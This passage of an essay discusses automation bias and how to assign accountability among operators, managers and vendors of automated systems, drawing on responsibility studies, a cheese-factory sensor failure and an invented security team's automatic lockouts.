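Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five opinions are anecdotal, but the managers had a point. The operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier and would have known that the alert was almost certainly false, because a tank normally lasts four hours. The calculation includes only obeying the alert or climbing the tank, so it omits this call, the easiest check. An analyst who can telephone the payroll clerk has a similar option. But the managers' answer overlooks the sensors, which the factory knew failed every month.

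*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a controlled experiment that partly supports the same concern. Thirty students did the inspection task while 30 others watched. Both groups recognized that the inspectors contributed less when the system was good. But the observers saw a smaller difference in the inspectors' contribution between the good and the poor system than the inspectors did, so they gave too little weight to the system's ability. The bias was modest, and overall the observers did not rate the inspectors as more responsible than the inspectors rated themselves.

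Studies of public opinion have found similar results. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked people to rate the responsibility of a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer, and concluded that drivers are blamed even for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and held the other people and companies connected with the AI less responsible. A vendor or an employer could therefore reduce its own share of the blame by adding a supervisor, even one with no power to intervene.

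### Accountability that follows control

The usual reply to Elish's concern is to place accountability higher up. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and military robots act in collaboration with humans, not independently. Humans initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do, so there is less reason to fear that nobody is responsible. For security software, this would mean that accountability belongs to whoever can enable, limit or stop a class of action, and that the analyst on duty would answer only for what she could have done at the time.

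In the cheese factory, the operator could obey an alert, inspect the tank or make a call. Management could fit a second sensor, or require a call before anyone washed a recently filled tank, and either measure would have prevented the loss on every shift. Under this reply, the operator would explain why he made no call, and a manager would explain why the factory tolerated a fault that appeared every month. This divides accountability more fairly than the four respondents did, and is more likely to prevent further losses of milk.

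The laboratory evidence supports the reply less directly. Accountability reduced errors in experiments where people had a way to do better, such as instruments they could check. In the hiring study, urging people to do better without giving them better information did not help. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the bias to technical design and organizations as well as to users, and an analyst usually has little influence over the first two. But the experiments tested people who made decisions one at a time, so they do not show whether a head of security who must answer for a year of lockouts sets better limits than one who does not have to.

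Dividing the functions among several people could also weaken each person's sense of duty. *Check the box!* calls this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people who share a task unconsciously leave it to their colleagues or to the machine. The risk is smaller if each person has a separate job than if three people jointly "oversee lockouts". With separate jobs, the SOC manager can explain why the cap is ten an hour, and the reviewer can explain why nobody noticed that half the lockouts were wrong.

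Moving accountability upward can also create a new crumple zone higher up, as it would have for a customer who had to answer for CrowdStrike's updates without a setting to delay them. To check for this, the invented company could ask the SOC manager to switch off automatic lockouts, change the cap and pull up last month's errors during a quiet period, before it puts her name in the table. If she needs the vendor's permission for any of these, the company should either get her that control or record who has it.
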